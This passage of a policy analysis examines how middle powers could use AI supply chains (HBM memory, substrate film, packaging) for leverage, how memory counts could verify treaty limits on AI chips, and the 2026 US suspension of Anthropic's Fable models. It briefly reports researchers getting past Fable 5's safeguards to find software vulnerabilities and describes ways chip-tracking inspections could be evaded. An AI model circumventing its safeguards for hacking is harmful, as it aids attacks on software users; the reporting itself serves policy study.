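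But the film's low price also helps buyers. The four largest American chip designers spent more than $50 billion on components in 2025. On the same assumption, a year's supply of film would have cost them about $0.5 billion, and a year's supply of HBM more than $30 billion. The film is a partly cured resin that has to stay cold and can't be stored for years, but companies could stockpile finished substrates instead. They could also pay for a second supplier. Ajinomoto planned to expand its capacity by half for about ¥25 billion (well under $200 million), about a hundredth of the cost of a new memory factory.

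Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's formula for the damage from a supply cut-off shows that the leverage from a small input is fragile. The table applies the formula to an accelerator's components, with returns to scale (β) close to 1, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Loss of output without film (1% of costs) | Loss of output without HBM (63%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
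| 1.1 | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 22% |

Losing the film does enormous damage when nothing can replace it, but almost none once buyers have even a mediocre alternative. Losing HBM does serious damage even when substitutes are fairly good, because buyers spend so much on it.

This makes a small input more useful for a sudden cutoff than for a long negotiation. A government that wants a concession has to make its threat known, and buyers will then stock up and look for other suppliers, as South Korean chipmakers did after Japan's 2019 restrictions. They can do that cheaply with film and glass cloth, but not with HBM, at least while the shortage lasts. Japan might win a promise of lasting access to frontier models by threatening to restrict film exports, but the United States would have less and less reason to keep that promise as new suppliers qualified.

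Japan would also find it hard to limit the threat to AI. Ordinary PC and server processors need the same film, so a general ban would affect far more than AI. To impose a narrower ban, Japan would have to trace the film through substrate makers to particular customers. Ibiden, a Japanese firm that makes many of Nvidia's substrates, would be among the first companies to suffer.

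## Could memory supplies be used to count and limit AI chips?

Every leading accelerator needs HBM, so the total amount of HBM produced sets an upper limit on how many could have been built. If governments ever agree to limit AI development, each will want evidence that the others are complying. Counting HBM could provide some of that evidence, and it would give memory-producing countries a role that doesn't depend on threats.

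The small number of suppliers makes it practical to count AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

HBM output is also a clearer indicator of AI chip production than processor output, because almost every HBM stack goes into an accelerator. Inspectors at a logic plant would have to separate AI chips from a much larger number of phone and computer chips.

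### Following a stack from factory to data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of AI chips to nuclear material accountancy, in which plant operators record what comes in and goes out, and inspectors check that the amounts add up. For memory, the records could look like this:

| Firm | What it would report | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
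| Memory maker | Good stacks by serial number, rejected stacks, shipments to each customer | Wafers used, customers' receipts |
| Packaging firm | Stacks received, attached, destroyed and in stock; accelerators finished | Memory makers' shipments, logic dies used |
| Chip designer or server builder | Accelerators received and sold, by serial number | Packaging firm's output, export filings |
| Data centre | Accelerators installed, moved and retired | Sales records, visits to the site |

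At each stage, the number of missing stacks is the opening stock plus receipts, minus the stacks used, destroyed or still in stock. Suppose a packaging plant starts the month with 500,000 stacks and receives 4 million. It attaches 3.9 million to working accelerators, destroys 70,000 in failed packages and has 520,000 left at the end. That leaves 10,000 missing, enough for 1,250 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators.

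Memory records are especially useful because they come from a different company than TSMC, usually in a different country. TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does most of the packaging, so false TSMC records could hide accelerators at both stages. To hide them from a memory count as well, someone would have to falsify the records of SK hynix, Samsung or Micron to match.

A small version of this system already exists in the US licence exception for slower HBM, which stops shipments if the exporter leaves more than 1% of the memory unaccounted for.

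### How much could go missing?

Allowing 1% of memory stacks to go missing would be far too loose for the whole industry. Each B300 accelerator uses eight 36 GB stacks. If the world made 30 million stacks a year, the missing 1% would be 300,000 stacks, enough for up to 37,500 B300s. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, so the loss would fall within that range.

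Actual production is about four times as high:

1. *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026 are expected to exceed 100 billion* (2026), a short news item, reports that Samsung expects to ship more than 10 billion gigabits this year. (The headline's figure is ten times the one in the text, and only the lower one fits Samsung's revenue.) Ten billion gigabits is 1.25 billion GB, or about 35 million stacks of 36 GB.
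2. TrendForce forecast in March that Samsung would supply 28% of the world's HBM bits in 2026. That implies a world total of about 124 million stacks.
3. The growth in computing power gives a similar figure. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will gain 32 million. A B300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so this equals nearly 13 million B300s, with about 100 million stacks.

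At 120 million stacks a year, a 1% loss would be enough for 150,000 B300s, more than Barnett's upper figure. To keep the loss below 100,000 accelerators, inspectors could lose track of no more than 0.67% of a year's stacks, and to keep it below 10,000, no more than one stack in 1,500. A thief could also accumulate the same number by taking fewer stacks each year over several years.

That precision is plausible for finished HBM stacks because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, often have to measure powders and liquids, which always leaves some error.

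Scrap would be harder to control. With a packaging yield of 98%, about 2.4 million stacks a year would end up in failed packages. If a packaging firm falsely reported one in 30 of those as destroyed, it could hide enough memory for 10,000 accelerators. Memory makers reject many more stacks before shipping. At a 70% yield, they would discard about 51 million for every 120 million good ones. Inspectors would need to see the rejects, or at least a random sample of them, tested and crushed.

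Most thieves couldn't use loose memory stacks without logic dies and a packaging plant. But Chinese chip companies have both, and Huawei has already built accelerators with stockpiled Samsung memory.

### What outsiders can count today

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the closest thing to a public account of the world's HBM. Suppliers do not consistently report how much HBM they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the size of the market in dollars by dividing a supplier's estimated HBM revenue by its estimated market share. It then subtracts what the four American designers probably used.

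Matching HBM supplies to chip designers has revealed one very large diversion, the Chinese stockpiling of late 2024. Epoch AI could not match about $2.65 billion of HBM from the fourth quarter of that year to any of the four designers. If each stack held 16 GB and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte, Samsung's reported sale of 7 million stacks to China that December would explain half to nearly two thirds of the gap.

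The four designers accounted for about 90% of the HBM market in 2025. A 10% gap in this year's production would be 12 million stacks, enough for 1.5 million B300s. A count based on public estimates would miss anything much smaller. Such estimates can therefore show that a country is stockpiling on a huge scale, but enforcing a limit on training would require access to company records.

### What the proposals ask of suppliers

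The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly below the scale of leading models in 2025. Its main requirements for the supply chain are:

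- Inspectors track new AI chips from the first stage of production until a declared data centre installs them. The stages include making the HBM as well as the logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly.
- Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor stops making AI chips.
- Governments register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before chips move.
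- The treaty's executive council may cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly for approved uses.

A memory count could help enforce the production cap, but the cap itself should not be a number of stacks. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight stacks, like the B300, but nearly three times the memory bandwidth. A fixed allowance of stacks would let computing power keep growing with each generation. Scher and colleagues measure chips by operations per second, which they consider more important than memory. The count would also not help with the smallest clusters that the treaty covers, since 16 H100s are equivalent to about six B300s, which have 48 stacks in total.

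*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, explains why inspectors should follow chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A covert data centre may be hard to find, and a developer could spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors would record the chips once, at the factory or in a declared data centre, and then track them with cameras, visits or location-reporting hardware. Physical inspections could begin immediately, but the location-reporting hardware needs better protection against tampering.

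Barnett, also at MIRI, wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated so that they can still restrain AI later. The plan would allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections. This would benefit Samsung and SK hynix by making it harder for new competitors to start. New American memory factories would give inspectors more sites to visit, but CXMT's expansion is a bigger problem for the plan, because a count that left out China would miss all the HBM that CXMT makes.

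In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals, including both MIRI documents. Six would track chip production and three would inspect the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production monitoring feasible because so few companies make HBM and other essential parts, but they assess only the technology, not legal or commercial obstacles.

### Where would South Korea and Taiwan fit in?

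Under the MIRI proposals, memory-producing states would do a great deal of work but have little authority. Scher and Thiergart focus on how the United States and China could check on each other. Barnett expects each country to bring in its allies.

In the draft treaty, the United States and China are the only initial members of the executive council, and both must agree to its decisions. They could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which could describe South Korea. Until South Korea joined, the two countries could cap the output of one of its most valuable industries without its consent. Sales of chipmaking equipment between treaty members would also need the council's unanimous approval. If that rule covered memory equipment, China could block the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to SK hynix.

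Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's plants without requiring China to recognise Taiwan as a state.

### Chips the count would miss

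Counting new memory does nothing about accelerators that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, ten times Barnett's upper figure. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a government might manage to hide one with 10,000 to 100,000.

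Chips also become harder to track after packaging. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia's chips reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. They rate export document checks as having low effectiveness because companies can forge papers and obscure their ownership. Physical inspections are better but not foolproof. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working servers with copied serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

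Avellar and Grunewald prefer a method that measures how quickly a chip responds to signals from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is farther away, because a busy network can also cause delay. The method reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. Memory records would fill part of that gap by showing how many chips should eventually start responding.

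Chip designers could also put less memory in each accelerator. Halving the number of stacks in each would double the number of accelerators a thief could build from a missing batch, and chips without HBM wouldn't be counted.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem in the long run. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table starts with a model that takes 100,000 B300s to train today and assumes HBM production stays at 120 million stacks a year.

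| When the model is trained | Accelerators needed | Share of one year's stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 0.67% |
| After one year, at 3-fold progress | 33,000 | 0.22% |
| After two years, at 3-fold progress | 11,000 | 0.07% |
| After one year, at 60-fold progress | 1,700 | 0.01% |

A good count of memory might remain useful for several years at the slow rate, but at the fast rate it would soon be unable to rule out a dangerous training run. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms, although counting memory could not verify compliance with that restriction.

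### Secrecy and legal authority

Memory makers would probably object to giving inspectors their records, though much of the information is already for sale. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) gives subscribers quarterly figures for each of the three main suppliers' HBM output. Yields, prices and how much each customer gets are more sensitive, and accurate scrap records would reveal yields.

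South Korea would have a particular reason to keep Chinese inspectors out, because its prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. One compromise would follow a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for monitoring production. Under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, inspectors stayed outside certain factories and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles that came out. Inspectors could likewise count sealed trays of HBM at the factory gate, but they would still need a way to check that rejected stacks were really defective.

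Legal authority is a harder problem. According to Avellar and Grunewald, general US record-keeping rules for exporters do not cover inventory logs, although some approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year. Tracking chips through foreign companies' records may be impractical without formal agreements between governments. Shipments of Korean HBM to TSMC also need no US licence, so Washington cannot require reporting as a licence condition. South Korea and Taiwan have the most direct authority over the factories, and a reliable count would need their help.

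### Counting without coercion

Farrell and Newman distinguish between watching what passes through a hub and shutting others out of it. South Korea could shut others out on its own by stopping HBM shipments, at least if its courts allowed it. But it would need other countries' cooperation to run a useful count, because inspectors would also need records from TSMC, American chip designers and data centres around the world, including in China.

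Using the same system to count AI chips and to limit them would make the count less reliable. A government could use a record of which customer receives each memory stack to identify whom a cut-off would hurt most. Buyers who feared a cut-off would have reason to hide their stocks and pay for new suppliers, which would make the supply chain harder to monitor. Middle powers that hoped to force a halt in AI development by withholding memory would create the same fear.

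Some proposals combine the two anyway. Belfield's proposal would let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted inspections of their AI industry. Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. In both, the threat of losing chips gives countries a reason to accept the count.

South Korea's best chance to bargain over such a treaty would be before joining it. It could offer to open its HBM factories to inspectors in return for a seat on the council, or at least a veto over limits on its own output. After joining, it could no longer bargain with that access, because the draft requires any factory that inspectors cannot monitor to stop making AI chips.

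## Would middle powers do better as a coalition?

In June 2026 a US order cut foreigners off from two of the most capable AI models, and allied governments mostly pleaded with Washington individually to restore access. A joint threat to withhold memory, lithography machines and packaging materials together would probably have helped them less than one might expect, because a few countries control the most valuable inputs and have a lot to fear from a dispute with the United States.

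### The Fable directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against being used for hacking, so the company gave it only to vetted organisations that wanted to find weaknesses in their own software. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

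The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason in the letter but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to all foreigners. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, because a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never receives the model's code or weights. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

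Accounts of the motive differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. VOI's *Anthropic Opens Seoul Office, US AI Export Controls a Big Shadow* relays a Washington Post report that the policy began when officials learned that a South Korean telecoms company they were suspicious of might get Mythos. If that is right, South Korea's importance as a memory supplier didn't protect it from American suspicion.

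The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research.

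### How allies responded

Allied governments complained, lobbied and talked about building their own models:

- The European Commission said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. It then held its own talks with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) recounts.
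- President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist", asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI companies, Newsday (2026) reported.
- Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but that countries should learn from the episode and diversify, according to Fortune (2026).
- Britain asked for an exemption for itself. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites an unnamed source who gave this "zero chance".
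- South Korea's science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing possible responses. Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the state internet security agency had received Mythos earlier that month and now lost it, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models* (2026).

Allies made some joint effort at the G7 summit in France, where leaders discussed with Lutnick a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. But no government seems to have threatened to withhold chips, machines or materials. Anthropic's concessions explain the reversal better than allied pressure, since the company fixed the problem officials had complained about and gave them more oversight. City AM reports that officials expected any reversal to apply to everyone, which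 left little room for a special deal with an ally.

Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration had a domestic cybersecurity aim and never seriously considered the effect on allies. Kessler's account of a decision made without other departments fits this view. If Leicht is right, even strong leverage might not have prevented the order, because a threat deters only officials who think about it before they act. A coalition would therefore have to state in advance what it would do if its members lost access, and make sure the Commerce Department knew.

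### What the proposals would demand

The episode prompted several plans for middle powers and made older ones more urgent. The plans differ in what members would risk and what they would want in return.

| Plan | What members would offer or threaten | What they would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pool scarce inputs | Withhold them together | Access to American models |
| Chips for access | Keep supplying the United States, or turn to China | Equal access, then limits on superintelligence |
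| Integration | Supply parts, factories and data centres | Access through ordinary contracts |
| A joint frontier model | Withhold inputs if American chips stop coming | Continued chip sales |
| A treaty against superintelligence | Trade restrictions that rise to full isolation | An end to dangerous AI research |

The first plan comes from the venture investor Judith Dada, who sketched it in *The Economist* after the shutdown, and from the Substack writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*. Dada would combine ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent. guywj accepts that ASML alone gave the Dutch almost no leverage, as Dylan Rogers's interviews suggest, but thinks a group could hold out better against American retaliation. If the plan failed, the members would have lost little and could use the same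 alliance for something more ambitious.

Some items on this list would work better as threats than others. American companies would notice within months if shipments of Korean memory chips stopped, but Norway cannot withhold electricity from data centres in Texas, and British researchers can move to California. The list also leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the logic dies and does most of the packaging.

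Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China in return for continued access to frontier models. They would also threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused. If they did so, the United States would lose those supplies and its main rival would gain them.

The countries with the most to sell would struggle to make a credible threat to supply China. Taiwan would be strengthening a country that claims it as territory, and South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. A Dutch threat would be somewhat more credible, but ASML needs American parts.

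Forethought also suggests that allies should be able to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, so that a deal could last once the United States no longer needed its suppliers. It intends this for a later stage, when governments have understood what superintelligence would mean. The United States seems very unlikely to agree to it during a dispute over model access. Forethought also makes a milder suggestion, which is to host data centres for American AI companies. Hosting would not have preserved foreign access in June, because Anthropic had to shut out foreigners wherever the hardware was, but it would have given the host country something to withhold in return.

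### Leicht's two options

Leicht prefers integration, in which the United States builds the models and middle powers supply parts, advanced manufacturing and data centres that American companies come to depend on. Neither side threatens the other. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said middle powers should aim for a minimal mutual dependency. According to the accompanying summary, however, the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild the same industries at home.

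South Korea and Taiwan are already about as integrated into this supply chain as a country can be. South Korean organisations still briefly lost access to newer models in June, though older models kept working. Integration may help a country regain access quickly more than it helps prevent interruptions.

Leicht's second option is for middle powers to build their own frontier model, which would take about four years and $500 billion. The parts of the estimate add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

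| Item | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power while the data centres are built | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents | 3 |

Leicht calls these figures educated guesses and expects the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Five American companies will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings, but much of that money is for serving customers, which the joint project would not have to do at first.

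Even with enough money, the project would depend on American chips. It needs about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. At eight HBM stacks each, they would use 24 million stacks, about a fifth of the world's output in 2026. The United States could block the sale, as it would have little reason to help others build a model like the one it had just restricted. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. That threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the project.

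This is a sensible use of leverage because the demand is small, at least while Washington does not expect the project to succeed. Washington would only have to keep allowing sales that earn Nvidia money. But Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, and expects the core to be the EU, Canada and Australia. That group would have ASML but no HBM producer. A halt in EUV exports would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, and the project hopes to recruit South Korea.

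Talent appears to be less of an obstacle. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which also favours joint development, finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American laboratories long ago. The joint project would have to pay them to come back, and Leicht budgets at least $10 billion just to replace the shares they would give up.

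Leicht does not expect any of this to happen, because no treasury would take on such a risk for a speculative project. guywj objects that this makes dependence look like the only alternative, when a coalition to bargain for access would cost far less.

### A coalition to stop superintelligence

The last plan in the table instead calls for middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, on the view that it could lead to human extinction or to permanent domination by one country. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and refuse to import AI services from them. Penalties would rise to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation as a country pursued more dangerous research. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would also accept inspections, such as the tracking of AI chips.

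The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30% of output but only about 9% of population, so they would meet only the first condition. Adding India would raise their population share to about 27%. Without India, they would need several other very populous countries to join.

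Neither test measures control over chips, so the agreement could take effect without South Korea, Taiwan or the Netherlands. Its export controls would then do little to slow American AI companies. The members would have to rely on the other trade penalties and bear the cost of those themselves.

Timing matters because once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept almost any temporary loss to get there first. Even full economic isolation might then harm it less than giving in. A coalition that wants to stop AI development therefore needs far more power than one that wants access, and needs it sooner.

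### When does pooling add leverage?

Suppliers in this example are three countries, and the United States would again lose 60 over six months if accelerator production stopped completely. If only some of the countries stopped supplying, its loss would depend on what they sell.

Suppose first that all three countries make the same product, that each supplies a third of it, and that each can raise its output by half. If one stops, the other two make up the difference and the United States loses nothing. If two stop, the remaining country can supply half of what is needed, so the loss is 30. If their factories are already full, however, each country that stops removes a third of supply. Finally, suppose that each makes a different part and that no accelerator works without all three.

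| What the three countries sell | One stops | Two stop | All three stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product, with spare capacity | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Same product, sold out | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Different essential parts | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Pooling matters most in the first row, where no country can do any damage alone. It adds no damage in the last row, because a single country can already stop production.

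Washington would try to break up the coalition by offering each member a separate deal. Suppose three members want assured access to American models, and Washington would lose 10 by granting it or 4 by buying off any one country. If the three sell the same product and have spare capacity, Washington can buy off two of them for 8, which is better than granting access. The third can then do no harm, because the other two can replace its output. If they have no spare capacity, the last supplier can still cause a loss of 20. Washington would then have to buy off all three for 12, so granting access is the better choice. The same is true if they sell different essential parts.

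A coalition of memory producers would be harder to break up during a shortage than after it. The difficulty also depends on whether Washington believes the last supplier would act alone. Two deals cost 8 and granting access costs 10, so the deals are the better option only if the expected loss from the last supplier is below 2. For that, the chance that it acts alone must be below 10% if it is sold out, and below about 3% if it makes an essential part.

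### Which real inputs fit together?

The two main suppliers, South Korea and Taiwan, sell different essential parts. The table uses the earlier formula for a one-year halt, with the world's AI computing capacity normally growing 2.6-fold a year.

| Who stops for a year | Share of new accelerators still built | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea stops HBM | 21% | 8.4 months |
| Taiwan stops packaging | 10% | 10.1 months |
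| Both | 10% | 10.1 months |
| South Korea stops HBM, and Japan and Taiwan stop Micron's DRAM | Close to none | Nearly 12 months |

If Taiwan had already stopped packaging, South Korea would add nothing to the delay by joining in, because Micron could supply enough memory for the few accelerators that packaging firms elsewhere could finish. If South Korea had acted first, Taiwan would add about seven weeks to the delay by joining.

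Micron is a closer case of one supplier replacing another, and most of its memory comes from Japan and Taiwan. If the Japanese and Taiwanese governments also stopped its shipments, the delay would grow by up to three and a half months. But they would have to interfere directly with an American company's property, a much more hostile act than restricting their own firms.

A Dutch ban on new lithography machines would add very little in the first year, because existing factories could keep running. It would matter more later, because the United States can end its dependence on Korean memory only by building new factories, and those need machines from the Netherlands and Japan.

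In the earlier example, the United States lost 10 in the first month of a cut-off, and substitutes then reduced its monthly loss by 1 each month. After ten months it had lost 55 in total, while a middle power facing mild retaliation had lost 80. If other coalition members could keep the substitutes from arriving, the United States would lose 10 every month, or 100 in total, which is more than the middle power's 80.

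This is the best supply-chain argument for pooling. The Netherlands and Japan would mainly prolong the damage from a memory halt rather than increase its immediate effect. Their block would still be slow and incomplete, because Micron's first Idaho factory is due to produce wafers in mid-2027 and presumably has many of its machines already. The two countries would also risk a great deal to protect South Korea's bargaining position rather than their own.

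### Would the members hold together?

A member that considers a separate deal has to guess what the others will do. Suppose it gains 9 if the coalition wins, loses 6 to retaliation if the coalition collapses, and can have a separate deal worth 3 today. With a probability *q* that the others hold out, staying is better if:

9*q* − 6(1 − *q*) > 3

That requires *q* to be above 60%. If there are two other members, both are needed, and they decide independently, each must be at least about 77% likely to hold out (0.77² ≈ 0.6). With four others, the figure rises to about 88%. Adding members can therefore give each one more reason to doubt that the coalition will hold, even if it looks stronger from outside.

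If every member paid a deposit in advance and a defector lost 6, taking the separate deal would leave it 3 worse off than before, and staying would make sense at any *q* above 20%. Leicht proposes something similar for the joint model, in which countries commit money, talent and infrastructure that they cannot take back if they leave. The draft treaty against superintelligence addresses the same problem by fixing penalties in advance, so that all members impose them at the same time and Washington can't tell which one to blame.

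Coalition members could share the lost sales fairly easily. At the third quarter's rate, the two Korean companies earn about $65 billion a year from HBM. Replacing all of it would cost the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea about 0.2% of their combined output. The actual cost could be smaller, since the companies would move wafers to ordinary DRAM.

Retaliation is harder to share, because the United States would choose which members to target. Instead of spreading tariffs thinly across all of them, it could put all the pressure on the member with the weakest government or the greatest need for protection. Other members could compensate that country for tariffs, but they couldn't replace the American nuclear umbrella over South Korea or American arms sales to Taiwan. In the interview with Reed, Leicht says the United States could hurt Europeans by withholding intelligence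 or support for Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy can deal with this kind of pressure. A country can resist it only by being more powerful in general.

### Do they want the same thing?

In June they all wanted the models back, which should have made cooperation easy, but Britain asked for an exemption for itself. If Washington had granted it, Britain would have had less reason to support everyone else. This is like the separate deal in the example, except that Britain asked for it before a coalition existed.

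France used the crisis to argue for its own AI industry. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians from several parties in France and the Netherlands who called for AI sovereignty. A country that invests in a domestic champion gains less from a deal for American models and may want its companies to stop buying them. In South Korea, Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times that the country should use its strength in chips to become a "trusted partner" of the United States. Joining a coalition against Washington would put that relationship at risk.

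The goals of access and a halt conflict even more directly. Members of the treaty against superintelligence would refuse AI services from countries outside it. If the United States stayed out, members would give up the models that an access coalition wants. A government could support access now and a halt later, but it could hardly threaten to withhold memory chips for both reasons at once, because US officials would not know which concession would end the dispute.

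A more modest group could agree to seek a narrow promise from the United States, such as 90 days' notice, except in emergencies, before it cuts off a model that members already use. That notice would have given allies time to prepare in June, and Washington would give up much less than if it guaranteed permanent access. The promise would also suit countries that are building their own models and need American ones in the meantime.

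### Pax Silica

The United States leads the largest existing group, Pax Silica. This State Department initiative covers supply chains for AI, chips, energy and critical minerals, and aims to reduce dependence on China. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories.

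Membership did not protect access to models. Britain, Japan and South Korea had been members for six months when the Fable order came, and it made no exception for them. Ten more countries signed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, while both models were still switched off. Governments evidently valued a place in an American supply chain even though they had just seen that it did not guarantee access to models. They may also have hoped that membership would help them qualify as trusted partners later.

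The commitments are mostly about cooperation and investment. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced a scheme called Pax Pass for members that ship AI supply-chain goods through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Members could also sign a separate statement on AI policy, and 35 countries had done so by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. So the one group that unites many chip suppliers encourages them to regulate AI less.

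Pax Silica could still be useful to South Korea and Japan. They already meet other suppliers there, and could jointly ask for notice or consultation before the next model restriction. They could not easily use the group to plan a boycott of the United States, which runs it.

### The Paris Call and safety terms

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is closer to what advocates of AI safety want but has no connection to chip supplies. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did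 not sign.

At the G7 lunch in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, came closer to linking chips and safety. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, he suggested that countries cooperate on access to frontier models, chip trade that excludes China, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. The lunch ended without binding commitments.

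No government seems to have made the supply of chips, memory or chipmaking machines depend on how safely the buyer develops AI. The United States attaches many conditions to its chip exports, but these conditions mainly concern who gets the computing power and whether it could help China. Proposals to tie chip supply to safety, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, have not been adopted.

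A supplier country could start with a much smaller condition. Microsoft buys memory and has already promised to share alerts about serious incidents. South Korea could ask other large buyers for the same promise when its companies negotiate new long-term contracts. Buyers would lose little by agreeing, and Seoul would not have to threaten to halt supplies.
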